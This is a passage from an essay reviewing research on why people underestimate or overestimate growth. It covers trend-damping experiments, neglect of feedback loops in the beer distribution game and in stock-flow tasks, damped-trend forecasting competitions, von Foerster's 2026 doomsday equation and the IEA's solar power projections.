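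Keren's comparison of Canada and Israel is consistent with this. As Harvey and Reimers describe it, people in both countries saw tables of food prices that had risen exponentially over four years, and then forecast later prices. Both groups forecast too low, but the Israelis much less so. Keren attributed the difference to the Israelis' experience of higher food-price inflation. Israelis and Canadians differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the Israelis did have more experience with the kind of growth they had to forecast.

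Ideas about change that people learn from their culture may also shape what they expect. In *Culture, Change, and Prediction* (2001), Ji, Nisbett and Su showed 48 students in Michigan and 63 in Beijing twelve graphs, each with three points, of quantities such as world economic growth and the death rate from cancer. The students estimated the probability that the next value would be higher, lower or the same. On all twelve graphs, the American students thought the trend was more likely to continue than the Chinese students did. The difference was largest for accelerating trends.

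Another 75 American and 58 Chinese students marked where they expected the next two points to fall. The Americans mostly continued the trend between the second and third points, while the Chinese students more often predicted a slower change or a reversal. The Chinese students were also more confident. Ji and colleagues link the difference to a Chinese tradition in which an extreme state turns into its opposite, as when a full moon begins to wane.

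These results don't fit a simple version of the adaptation account, in which people's expectations come only from the growth they have lived through. Students in Beijing around the year 2000 had grown up during one of the fastest economic expansions in history, so they should have been more willing than the Americans to expect a steep rise to continue. The adaptation account could treat proverbs and schooling as part of a person's environment, but it would then be hard to predict what anyone will expect. The evidence is limited, since it comes from students at one university in each country, and three points give little information about a trend.

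Asking for probabilities nevertheless has an advantage over asking for a line on a graph, because someone who believes a trend will probably continue can still draw it too flat. The students who gave a reversal a high probability were stating what they expected to happen.

In some settings people expect trends to continue when they have little reason to. *Forecasting forecasts* describes evidence from football betting and the stock market that people overreact to recent success, expecting a run of good results to continue. It also cites experiments by Carlson and Shu in which three similar results in a row were enough for people to perceive a streak. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* says that people see trends in share prices that move at random, but expect real trends to flatten. A general habit of expecting trends to flatten would not produce both errors. People may have different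 expectations for sales and for share prices, or they may treat a run of wins differently from a line on a graph.

### From sales graphs to other kinds of growth

Most of the evidence for adaptation comes from graphs of sales and profits, and the label on a graph affects the forecast. In Experiment 3, people forecast higher values for profits than for losses, by about 2.5 pixels on average, and the difference grew the further ahead they forecast. Optimism could cause this, but so could an expectation that managers will act to stop rising losses. Harvey and Reimers slightly favour optimism, because they had found a similar difference for series without a trend. They suggest repeating the test with something nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. If the difference disappeared, that would be evidence that people expect someone to intervene.

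The format of a graph also affects forecasts. Reimers and Harvey found that people gave lower forecasts when sales figures appeared as bars than when the same figures appeared as a line. This held for both rising and falling trends, so bars did not simply increase damping. When the bars hung from the top of the graph, forecasts were no longer lower than those for lines. People's beliefs about how sales grow wouldn't depend on whether the figures were drawn as bars or a line, so researchers can't infer those beliefs directly from forecasts.

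The familiar slope has a similar problem. Harvey and Reimers measured steepness in pixels, but whoever draws a graph can make the same profits look steep or shallow by changing the vertical scale. People may have adapted to how fast companies usually grow, or only to how steep graphs usually look. An experimenter could distinguish these by showing the same labelled figures on differently stretched axes. If people's forecasts in pounds changed with the stretching, they would have adapted at least partly to how graphs look.

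None of the curves in these experiments was exponential, and all were mild compared with an epidemic. The steepest one in Experiment 1 would have risen by about a third over the eight forecast periods, while a quantity that doubles every three periods would rise more than sixfold. Applying a *w* from Experiment 2 to such growth would be a guess, because people might react differently once a forecast runs off the top of the graph.

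Whether people flatten even a straight-line trend may depend on the task. Ciccione and colleagues found little bias when people extended linear scatterplots. Their participants might have treated the task as geometry, whereas an adviser to a company has reasons to think about customers and competitors. The slopes and the amount of noise could also explain why the results differ.

The adaptation account also needs an independent measurement of the environment. Harvey and Reimers object that an account based on adjustment would be useless if it allowed people to adjust either too little or too much without predicting when they would do each. The adaptation account has the same weakness if researchers estimate the slope familiar to people only from the forecasts it is supposed to explain. They would have to measure how fast the quantities in someone's working life have grown, and then predict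 the slope at which that person's damping turns into anti-damping. If sales managers from fast-growing and shrinking industries damped the trend in the same graph equally, that would be evidence against the account.

Harvey and Reimers propose an experiment on whether expectations carry over from one subject to another. Some people would first forecast steep trends and others shallow ones, and then everyone would forecast the same medium trend. For half of each group, this last trend would be about the same subject as the earlier ones, and for the other half it would be about a different subject. If the earlier trends affected forecasts equally in both halves, experience with sales could shape what people expect of an epidemic or a new technology. If they had less effect when the subject changed, people would have to learn separately how each kind of growth behaves, and they would have little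 experience to go on with a new kind.

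## How do people reason about systems that contain feedback loops?

In experiments where people extend a sales graph, they can see how fast sales have grown but not why. In other experiments, psychologists describe the system behind the numbers, such as a food web or a chain of warehouses, and ask people to predict the effects of a change or keep the system under control. The results may help explain why people expect steep growth to flatten. People may believe that most processes limit themselves, or they may overlook feedback of every kind, including the positive loop that drives the growth, and so expect too little growth.

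Both explanations predict low forecasts when feedback is positive, so negative feedback is a better test. Suppose a system with a single loop receives a push of 1. One person overlooks the loop and expects only the push's direct effect. Another believes that every system resists change, and so assumes a loop gain of −0.5 regardless of the system. The table compares their answers with the true total effect.

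| | Positive feedback, loop gain 0.5 | Negative feedback, loop gain −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True total change | 2 | 0.67 |
| Answer of someone who overlooks the loop | 1 | 1 |
| Answer of someone who expects resistance | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both people's estimates are too low in the left column. In the right column, the person who overlooks the loop estimates too high, because the loop slows growth.

### Disturbances that fade as they spread

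In *Naive ecology*, the psychologist Peter White (1997) described a simple food web to participants and asked how disturbances would affect its species. Participants tended to judge that a disturbance has weaker effects the further it spreads from its origin. White called this the dissipation effect and noted that it is not typical of real food webs. Washington University in St. Louis' *Foundational concept of ecology tested by experiment* describes a disturbance that spread across two ecosystems and four trophic levels (steps in a food chain, starting with plants). This case shows that a disturbance can reach distant species, though not whether its effects weaken along the way.

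White (1999), in *The dissipation effect*, found the effect whether or not participants had a diagram of the food web, and whether they judged the situation after one year or after ten. It was strongest for periods soon after the disturbance. This could be reasonable, since distant species may not have had time to react, but the effect did not disappear entirely even for much later periods. In three further experiments, White ruled out the explanation that participants chose small numbers for distant species because they felt unsure about them.

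People seem to imagine a disturbance as something that gets used up or shared out. In *Naive analysis of food web dynamics*, White (2000) found that people expected smaller changes in species beyond a point where the path through the food web branches. They also expected larger changes in species at the edge of the web, with only one connection, than in equally distant species with more connections. White suggests that people think of a disturbance as a change in energy that spreads by influence and meets resistance on the way. But the effects of a population change need not be divided among species the way water is divided among branching pipes, where water that enters one branch cannot enter another. If disease kills most of the rabbits, foxes and hawks both lose prey, and the loss to one does not reduce the loss to the other.

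If people think about loops in the same way, they will expect an effect to return weaker than it started. In their view, the loop gain would always be below 1, so nothing could run away. White predicts the dissipation effect for any physical system that people can think about in terms of influence and resistance. But his participants judged how far a disturbance spreads through a web, not whether it returns to its starting point and grows.

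People may not think of an influence returning to its source at all. In *Common-sense construction of causal processes in nature* (1995), participants judged which human, plant and animal quantities affect which others. Their answers formed a linear network, in which human quantities tended to dominate and plants tended to affect animals more than the reverse. A purely linear network has no return path, so it contains neither positive nor negative feedback. The dissipation effect could therefore come from a belief that influences weaken, or from giving little thought to indirect effects. White found that the effect depended on the structure of the web, not on the number of links to the species in question. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which people give each further link a little less attention.

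### A balance in nature and in chance

According to the popular idea of a "balance of nature", if a population rises or falls too far, something will bring it back. Expecting a change to reverse over time in this way is different from expecting its effects to weaken with distance. Corinne Zimmerman and Kim Cuddington (2007), in *Ambiguous, circular and polysemous*, found that American undergraduates took the phrase to describe real ecosystems, even after instruction in ecology. But the students defined it in different and often contradictory ways, so it is hard to say what any of them would have predicted for a particular population.

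Some scholars hold a more careful version of the view that growth limits itself. In *Genetic Engineering and Human Mental Ecology*, Affifi (2017) draws on Gregory Bateson to argue that a runaway process inside a larger system cannot continue indefinitely. Either the larger system damps it, as when predators multiply and hold down a growing herd, or the process destroys the larger system, as some cancers do. Growth ends in both cases, but the larger system returns to balance only in the first.

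Studies of how people reason about chance give clearer evidence that they expect self-correction, even where there is none. In one problem used by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the average IQ of a city's schoolchildren is 100, and the first child tested in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. People are asked what average to expect for the whole sample. The other 49 children should average 100, so the answer is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, which is 101. Many people answer 100, as if later children had to score low to make up for the first. An extreme score has less effect on the average of a larger sample because it is a smaller part of the total, even if no low scores offset it.

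One child's score has no influence on the next child's, so this problem contains no feedback loop, and a person who ignored feedback altogether would get it right. To answer 100, a person must believe in a corrective force that doesn't exist. That makes the answer better evidence for such beliefs than any low forecast of exponential growth. However, the problem concerns random samples, and people don't treat all apparently random sequences this way, since they often expect a winning streak to continue.

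### The beer distribution game

Beliefs about self-correction also matter when people have to run a system. Acting whenever the present level differs from the desired one, as a thermostat does, works well if the action takes effect at once. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates what goes wrong with a delay by imagining a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes. The diner stops only when the first dinner arrives, by which time several more are on their way. The feedback is negative, because food reduces hunger, but the diner orders too much because they forget the meals they have already ordered.

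Sterman studied this mistake with the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next in the chain, and the factory player orders new production. Beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, each case of unfilled orders costs a dollar a week, and the team tries to keep its total cost down. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not discuss their plans.

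The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. Sterman calculated the benchmark by simulating the game with a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had, and choosing the settings that gave the lowest cost. He analysed 11 games with 44 players, who were MIT students and business executives. He had records of 48 games but discarded those with substantial bookkeeping errors. Games with the highest costs were slightly more prone to such errors, so the 11 games probably overstate the players' performance a little.

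A single small increase in demand caused large swings in orders and stocks. Stocks ran down and players ordered more, but little arrived for several weeks. Unfilled orders peaked at an average of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30. The swings grew with each player up the chain. At their peak, the factory's orders had risen by 28 cases, seven times the four-case increase in customers' weekly purchases.

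Sterman explained the players' orders with a formula:

order = expected demand + α·(T − stock − β·undelivered orders)

Here T is the player's target, α is the share of any shortfall that the player orders each week, and β is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On average, the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. In the simulations, costs were lowest with α = 1 and β = 1. Players' estimated β averaged only 0.34, and just five of the 44 took account of more than two thirds of their undelivered orders.

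The factory player in a team called Grizzly ignored cases already on order (β = 0) and ordered about two thirds of any shortfall each week (α = 0.65). The first delivery took three weeks to arrive, so the player ordered about twice the shortfall in total. The player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later rose to 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering only about five a week. In another team, Suds, the distributor's orders rose even more steeply, but the factory player counted everything on order and closed the gap gradually. This player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

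Ordering extra is sometimes a sensible precaution, since a wholesaler might doubt that the distributor can deliver in full, and a backlog costs twice as much as spare stock. But the same costs applied to the benchmark rule, and the Grizzly player had no unreliable supplier to guard against, because a factory in the game has unlimited capacity and a fixed delay. Uncertainty about customers doesn't fully explain the swings either, since they persist in versions of the game where all players know the distribution of demand.

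Enough beer was already on its way to end the shortage, but these players behaved as though it was not coming. They missed a negative feedback loop, which is the opposite mistake to believing that problems correct themselves.

Few players suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them after the game to sketch how customer demand had changed, most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases and then fell, and many blamed their results on fickle customers. When asked how to do better, many proposed forecasting demand more accurately, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a player from ordering too much if they ignored what was already on order.

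Sterman suggests that the same problem can arise in a market because each firm knows only its own plans, although he does not think that real managers forget about goods they have ordered. If ten developers notice a shortage of offices, each may start a building without knowing about the other nine.

### Stronger feedback in either direction

The beer game is complicated, and its players have partial information and limited time. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes a task in which one person manages investment in a simulated economy. Sterman had run a task of this kind before the beer game, giving participants complete information and unlimited time. They still produced large cycles when nothing outside the economy was cycling. This kind of economy also contains a positive loop, since investment creates demand and higher demand calls for more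 investment. Participants were insensitive to how their own decisions affected their surroundings, and they underestimated the delay between a decision and its effect.

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had participants adjust a stock while a disturbance kept moving it. Their adjustments also changed the disturbance, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this feedback. A shop that cuts its price to clear surplus stock could create similar feedback. The cut might start a fashion for the product, which would raise sales further, or prompt rivals to cut their prices, which would cancel some of the gain.

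Participants controlled the stock less well when the feedback was stronger, whether it was positive or negative. We would expect this if they didn't allow for the side effect when planning, because a stronger side effect would then leave them further from their target. If they had expected resistance everywhere, they should have had trouble with positive feedback and coped better with negative feedback. However, poor control doesn't show what someone believes, since strong feedback might make a system harder to control even for a person who fully understands it.

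Diehl could not show that the length of the delay mattered, which is surprising after the beer game, though many experiments in this field report that longer delays worsen control. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, again varied both delay and feedback strength.

People may also understand these systems better than their results suggest. Fu and Gonzalez report in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* that some researchers think humans lack the "cognitive machinery" for dynamic situations. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers tested the less drastic explanation that earlier experimenters had overloaded participants with tables of figures. In an inventory task, people who saw graphs performed better than people who saw tables, although the table group showed stronger signs of learning.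 Some of the poor performance in earlier studies may therefore be due to how the information was presented.

### Filling a bathtub

Part of the trouble may be more basic than feedback. To notice that enough beer is on its way, a player has to keep track of the beer ordered but not yet delivered, which rises with each order and falls with each delivery. Many people struggle to work out how such a quantity changes, even when they know exactly how much is added and removed, a difficulty called stock-flow failure.

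Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students answered correctly, according to *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018). In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman used a graph of people entering and leaving a department store. Most participants could identify when the most people entered, but many could not tell when the store was fullest. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, which may be long after entries peak.

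The climate version of the task has attracted the most attention because of its implications for policy. Participants see a curve of the carbon dioxide concentration in the air, which rises and then levels off by 2100, and sketch the emissions and absorption that would produce it. Many draw emissions with the same shape as the concentration, a habit known as the correlation heuristic. Participants also tend to draw emissions still above absorption after the concentration has levelled off, which is impossible.

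Suppose that people emit 10 units a year and that land and sea absorb 5. The amount in the air rises by 5 units every year for as long as those rates hold. If absorption stays at 5, cutting emissions to 7 slows the rise to 2 units a year, and only a cut to 5 stops it. Someone who assumes that the amount in the air follows the same pattern as emissions will think that steady emissions keep it steady, and that cutting emissions to 7 makes it fall. Kumar and Dutt link these mistakes to a preference for waiting before acting on climate change, though they list political affiliation and denial among its other causes.

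Plants and oceans do absorb more carbon dioxide as its concentration rises, but this negative feedback doesn't justify the first of those conclusions. Participants in the climate task draw the absorption themselves, so they can include as much of the feedback as they like. Whatever absorption they draw, the concentration can't stay constant while emissions exceed it.

The correlation heuristic makes people too optimistic about carbon dioxide, but it can also lead them to expect too much growth. If 20 patients leave a hospital every day and admissions rise from 10 to 15 a day, the number of patients keeps falling, by 10 a day at first and then by 5. Someone using the heuristic will expect the number to rise because admissions are rising. Stock-flow failure is therefore not evidence of a general belief that things level off. It is more like exponential growth bias, because a person can make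 either mistake while knowing everything relevant about the system.

### The loops people draw

Researchers can also ask people to describe a system themselves. Hamilton, Salerno and Fischer (2022), in *Cognition of feedback loops in a fire-prone social-ecological system*, interviewed 111 people who worked on or had a stake in reducing wildfire risk in part of Oregon. Each person listed the quantities that affect the risk or depend on it, and drew arrows to show which ones raise or lower others. Hamilton and colleagues then used software to find every closed loop in the drawings.

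The average map contained 3.7 loops, fewer than random maps with the same number of quantities and about as many arrows, even though the participants knew the region and its fires well. When Hamilton and colleagues merged the maps of two randomly chosen people, loops became more common than in comparable random maps. Each person had drawn arrows that formed loops when combined with someone else's, so knowledge of the loops was usually split between people.

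The loops that people did draw were more often positive than negative. If people generally believed that systems limit themselves, they would probably draw many negative loops. The larger share of positive loops may partly reflect a tendency to draw positive arrows. A loop of two arrows is positive if both arrows have the same sign. If four in five arrows are positive and the signs are assigned at random, 68 per cent of two-arrow loops will be positive, whatever the person thinks about feedback.

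Negative loops were more common when sudden events or human action were involved. Some participants described a fire as a wake-up call that leads people to clear flammable vegetation, which reduces their exposure to later fires. Long-term environmental trends appeared more often in positive loops. Experts on a system seem able to think of negative feedback, especially when people react to a sudden event, but they don't include it in every process.

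People can draw a feedback loop without noticing it. Schaffernicht (2017) examined how nine vineyard executives reasoned about strategy. Only three of them recognised any loops, and the group missed 90 per cent of the loops implied by their own accounts. A person's causal map can therefore include a loop that limits growth even though that person would leave it out of a forecast.

Groups, too, have drawn more positive loops than negative ones. D'Hooghe, Inaç and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the complex systems driving the perceived obesogenic environment among adults*, held workshops in two Belgian municipalities with 21 residents, local officials and members of local organisations, who diagrammed why people on low incomes eat unhealthily and walk too little. In one positive loop, a low income makes unhealthy food the affordable choice, poor diet leads to illness, and illness makes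 it harder to keep a job. The combined diagram has eight positive loops. Participants identified only one negative loop, in which ill people see a doctor, learn about healthy eating and change their habits. A second emerged during review for publication.

D'Hooghe and colleagues warn that the municipalities may have other stabilising processes, because the workshops concentrated on why a problem had grown worse and the organisers did not systematically ask about limits. The wording of a variable can also make a negative loop look positive. The wildfire study has a similar weakness, because people who work on a worsening problem have good reason to think about what makes it worse. Neither study shows that people prefer positive loops in general, and the wildfire maps also contained many negative loops, though fewer than positive ones.

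### Missing loops and imagined brakes

Economists have found that people also overlook feedback that comes from other people's behavior. When a city widens a congested road, traffic speeds up, which attracts more drivers and slows it down again. A resident who expects the full benefit to last has overlooked a negative feedback loop. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (2018), Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster let participants vote on the rules of a game they would play together. A majority voted against rules that cost them something directly but would have led everyone to cooperate. They also supported rules that benefited them directly but ended up hurting them by giving players a reason to stop cooperating. Participants underestimated how much a rule change would affect what others did, whether that helped or harmed them.

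When people run or describe a system, neglect of feedback fits the results better than a general belief that systems limit themselves. If they had held that belief, players of the beer game would have trusted the shortage to end, and voters would have expected the reactions that cancel a direct benefit. People who overlook feedback loops will still underestimate a runaway process, so a low forecast alone doesn't show whether someone overlooked the feedback or expected the growth to limit itself.

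Neglect doesn't explain why people expect later children to make up for one high IQ, or why they damp a straight-line trend when someone who ignored every hidden loop would extend the line. In those tasks people seem to add a correction of their own. The food-web judgements could reflect the same kind of correction or inattention to indirect effects. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same people two versions of one system, one with a positive loop and one with a negative loop, and ask how large the final change will be. A person who answered 1 in both columns of the table at the start of this section would be overlooking the loop, and a person who answered 0.67 in both would be expecting resistance.

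People who overlook feedback loops need to look for both positive and negative ones. If they notice only the positive loop driving growth, they may forecast runaway growth in a process that a negative loop limits.

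## When is it right to expect growth to stop by itself?

Anyone who expects growth to stop will be right eventually, because nothing physical can grow forever. A new product, for instance, runs out of people who haven't bought it yet. A forecaster also needs to know whether growth will stop within the forecast period and whether it will stop before it does harm. Statisticians have tested the expectation that growth will stop on thousands of real data series, most of them from business and economics, and on average it has improved their forecasts. Both relying on it and ignoring it have also led to some very large errors.

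### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

*The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis and colleagues, 1982) reports a competition in which experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 series, including company sales, industry sales, national economic figures and population statistics. The organisers held back the last 6 to 18 values of each series and compared the forecasts with them. Methods that extended a straight line typically overshot in long-range forecasts.

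Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, took a standard method of this kind and added a number, φ, that lets the trend fade. Their forecast for *m* periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × trend

where the level is a smoothed version of the latest values and the trend is the current growth per period. If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9 and the trend is 10 units, the forecast rises by 9 in the first period and 8.1 in the second, and the total rise never exceeds 90. A computer program chose φ for each series from its past values. The table gives the size of the errors on the 1,001 series, as percentages of the true values.

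| Periods ahead | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight line | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| All periods | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Damping reduced the mean error by about a tenth overall and by about a sixth at 12 periods. The median error fell much less, which suggests that damping helped mostly by preventing very bad forecasts for a minority of series.

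The gain also depended on the kind of series. In a sample of 111, most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The program damped only about a fifth of the yearly series, and its forecasts for them were about as accurate as straight lines. The quarterly and monthly series had more erratic trends. The program damped more than 70 per cent of those and did better than straight lines. Another method in the competition damped every trend. Its median error was among the lowest, but it made some extremely large errors because its long-range forecasts fell far below any series that kept growing strongly.

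A later competition, M3, had 3,003 series. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that the program selected some damping for 84 per cent of them and left almost no trend in about half of those. Only one method in M3 was more accurate than the damped trend, and that method uses half the slope of a straight line through the data.

*Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) acknowledges that the early arguments for damping did little to explain why it works or when it is best. It builds an explanation on the statistician R. G. Brown's idea of a series as a sequence of stretches, each with its own trend. Suppose a series is growing by 10 units per period, the trend has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and growth stops when the trend ends. The expected growth is then exactly what the damped formula gives with φ at 0.9, and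 the trend lasts nine more periods on average.

On this account, the forecast is an average of futures in which the trend continues at full strength and futures in which it has already stopped, so nothing needs to slow the growth gradually. For nine periods ahead, the forecast is a rise of 55 units, but there is a 39 per cent chance that the trend has continued and the rise is 90. A shop that orders thousands of products can use the average because its errors will partly cancel, but someone dealing with a single dangerous process needs to know that there is a 39 per cent chance of the full rise.

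These results support the people in Harvey and Reimers' experiments who flattened noisy sales graphs. They are much weaker evidence about compounding growth, because the comparison was with a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie did not let φ exceed 1. A higher value would have made the trend exponential, which they called "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. Some evidence supports their concern. Gardner cites a 1989 book by Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets and concluded that forecasts based on accelerating trends produced the largest errors.

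### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast of that kind appeared in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* that gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date on which the human population would approach infinity. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts their argument that people differ from other animals because they can communicate and form coalitions to solve their problems. Crowding slows the growth of a fruit fly population, but a larger human population might cooperate better and so grow faster.

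They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the population *N*:

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

If *k* is 1, the exponent is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. The solution is

N = C / (D − t)^k

where *t* is the year and *D* is the year in which the formula reaches infinity. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their results as a *C* of 179 billion, a *D* of 2026.87 and a *k* of 0.99. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

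| Start of year | Formula, billions | Actual population that year, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The population was above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. According to SciTechDaily, it fell below it in about 1993, though Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that it was still above in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the growing divergence between the two from the late 1970s.

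The population fell behind the formula in growth rate well before it did in size. In the formula, the growth rate is *k* divided by the years remaining, and it passed 2 per cent a year in 1977. The real rate had peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was below 2 per cent by 1977. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who puts the peak in the early 1960s, only a few years after the formula was published. The population's lead over the formula shrank from the late 1970s but lasted until the 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula was doing well for three decades after the peak. A list of follow-up articles on Umpleby's website includes his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987.

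World population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports United Nations figures of about four children per woman in the mid-1970s and 2.2 now. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.3 billion now to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Demographers connect the fall in births with schooling, contraception, city life and lower child mortality. Lower child mortality at first sped up population growth, but it later helped to slow it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them.

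Even without any of this, growth could not have followed the formula to the end. In *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, Newkey-Burden (2026) reports demographers' objection that biology limits how fast a population can double. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. Eighteen months before the date, the population would have had to double in nine months, which would require every woman and girl alive to bear twins. This limit is certain, but it offers little reassurance because the formula gives 120 billion people by that point.

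The fact that an equation stops being accurate is not by itself a reason to expect growth to slow. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same kind of curve from an equation in which each person's productivity rises with the population. The curve is an approximation that holds only while this feedback is weak, and it becomes inaccurate well before it reaches infinity. But the population grows even faster under the full equation than under the approximation. It levels off only if something is added to the equation that lowers births or raises deaths.

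Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/*N*, which falls to zero along a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. Fermi had likewise plotted a ratio that fell to zero at the threshold of his pile. From about 1800 to 2000, Yakovenko's points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. He suggests that hyperbolic growth has to break down once the population changes substantially within a human lifetime. He compares this to turbulence, where large-scale patterns break down at small scales. The analogy gives a rough idea of when growth should slow, but it doesn't explain why people had fewer children.

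In his new curve, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, while the UN expects growth for another half-century. The UN's figure for today is already slightly above his peak, though he used World Bank data, which run a little lower. So even with two decades of slowing growth to work with, forecasters can disagree about the peak by two billion people. The date of doomsday was just as uncertain. Yakovenko describes earlier fits that put it in 2030, 2040 or 2050, all matching the data up to 2000 reasonably well, and *End of the world in 2026?* finds a fairly good fit with a date around 2100.

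Von Foerster may never have believed in the date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the article as tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. The article described what would happen if growth continued as before, and it called for cutting the birth rate by about half. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960. But according to SciTechDaily, von Foerster and his two colleagues defended their mathematics and conclusions against demographers who called them "ridiculous". One of their replies, from 1962, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

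### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has used the same distinction to defend projections that were much too low. *The Economist* reported in June 2024 that the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009, when the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, and by 2023 it had 1,419 gigawatts, nearly six times the IEA's figure for 2030.

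The projection amounts to adding an average of 10.5 gigawatts a year. Capacity actually doubled about every two years until 2016 and about every 2.8 years from then until 2023. The percentage growth rate did fall, so it was correct in a sense to expect growth to slow. But even at the slower rate, the world added an average of 168 gigawatts a year.

Solar power grew like this partly because of a positive feedback loop. Manufacturers learn from experience, and the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total capacity ever built has doubled. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose orders give manufacturers more experience. In 2009 cost was the main limit on solar power's growth, and most projects needed subsidies. Growth weakened this limit, whereas in a logistic curve growth strengthens the limit.

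The IEA replies that its long-term outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario describes what would follow from a particular set of policies, and the main one in 2009 assumed that governments would adopt no new ones. Some did, notably China, which introduced a national subsidy for solar power in 2011. The reply is partly fair, because showing that a condition was false doesn't refute a conditional statement. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole series of outlooks. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions against the real figures, and his chart became well known because the same error kept recurring. Each edition started from the latest, higher level of yearly installations and projected that it would stay roughly flat. Policy changes can explain some of this, but part of the fall in price came from the growth itself.

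That reply does not apply to the five-year forecasts the IEA also publishes. Actual solar installations typically exceeded these by 235 per cent over most of the 2010s, according to the analyst Nat Bullard, cited in *The Economist*. More recently, in *Renewables 2025*, the IEA cut its forecast for the growth of all renewable power to 2030 by 5 per cent from the year before, largely because of policy changes in the United States and China. Policy can slow the growth of solar power, and a forecaster who had learned from the 2010s only to expect faster growth than the IEA does could miss that.

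### Two ceilings

A logistic curve looks exponential for most of its early rise, whatever its ceiling, so even a careful forecaster can't reliably avoid both kinds of error by watching for the first signs of slowing. The table compares two logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double each step.

| Step | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Ceiling 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,023 | about 1,024 |
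| 15 | about 31,700 | about 32,700 |
| 16 | about 61,500 | about 65,100 |
| 20 | about 511,900 | about 949,100 |
| 25 | about 971,100 | about 7,704,000 |
| 30 | about 999,100 | about 9,908,000 |

If every count may be wrong by 5 per cent, the difference between the curves does not exceed the possible error until step 16. Four steps later, the smaller process is at half its ceiling. Four steps of warning would be twelve days for an epidemic that doubles every three days and about a decade for solar power, so the warning's usefulness depends on how fast people can respond.

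The ceiling barely affects early growth, so an S-shaped curve fitted to the early part of a rise, including the rise in AI capabilities, can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

Suppose the process becomes dangerous at two million. With the lower ceiling it never reaches that size, and with the higher one it reaches it shortly after step 21. Both processes limit themselves, so someone who predicts at step 15 that growth will level off is right in either case, but still doesn't know whether there is any danger.

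### What to ask about a brake

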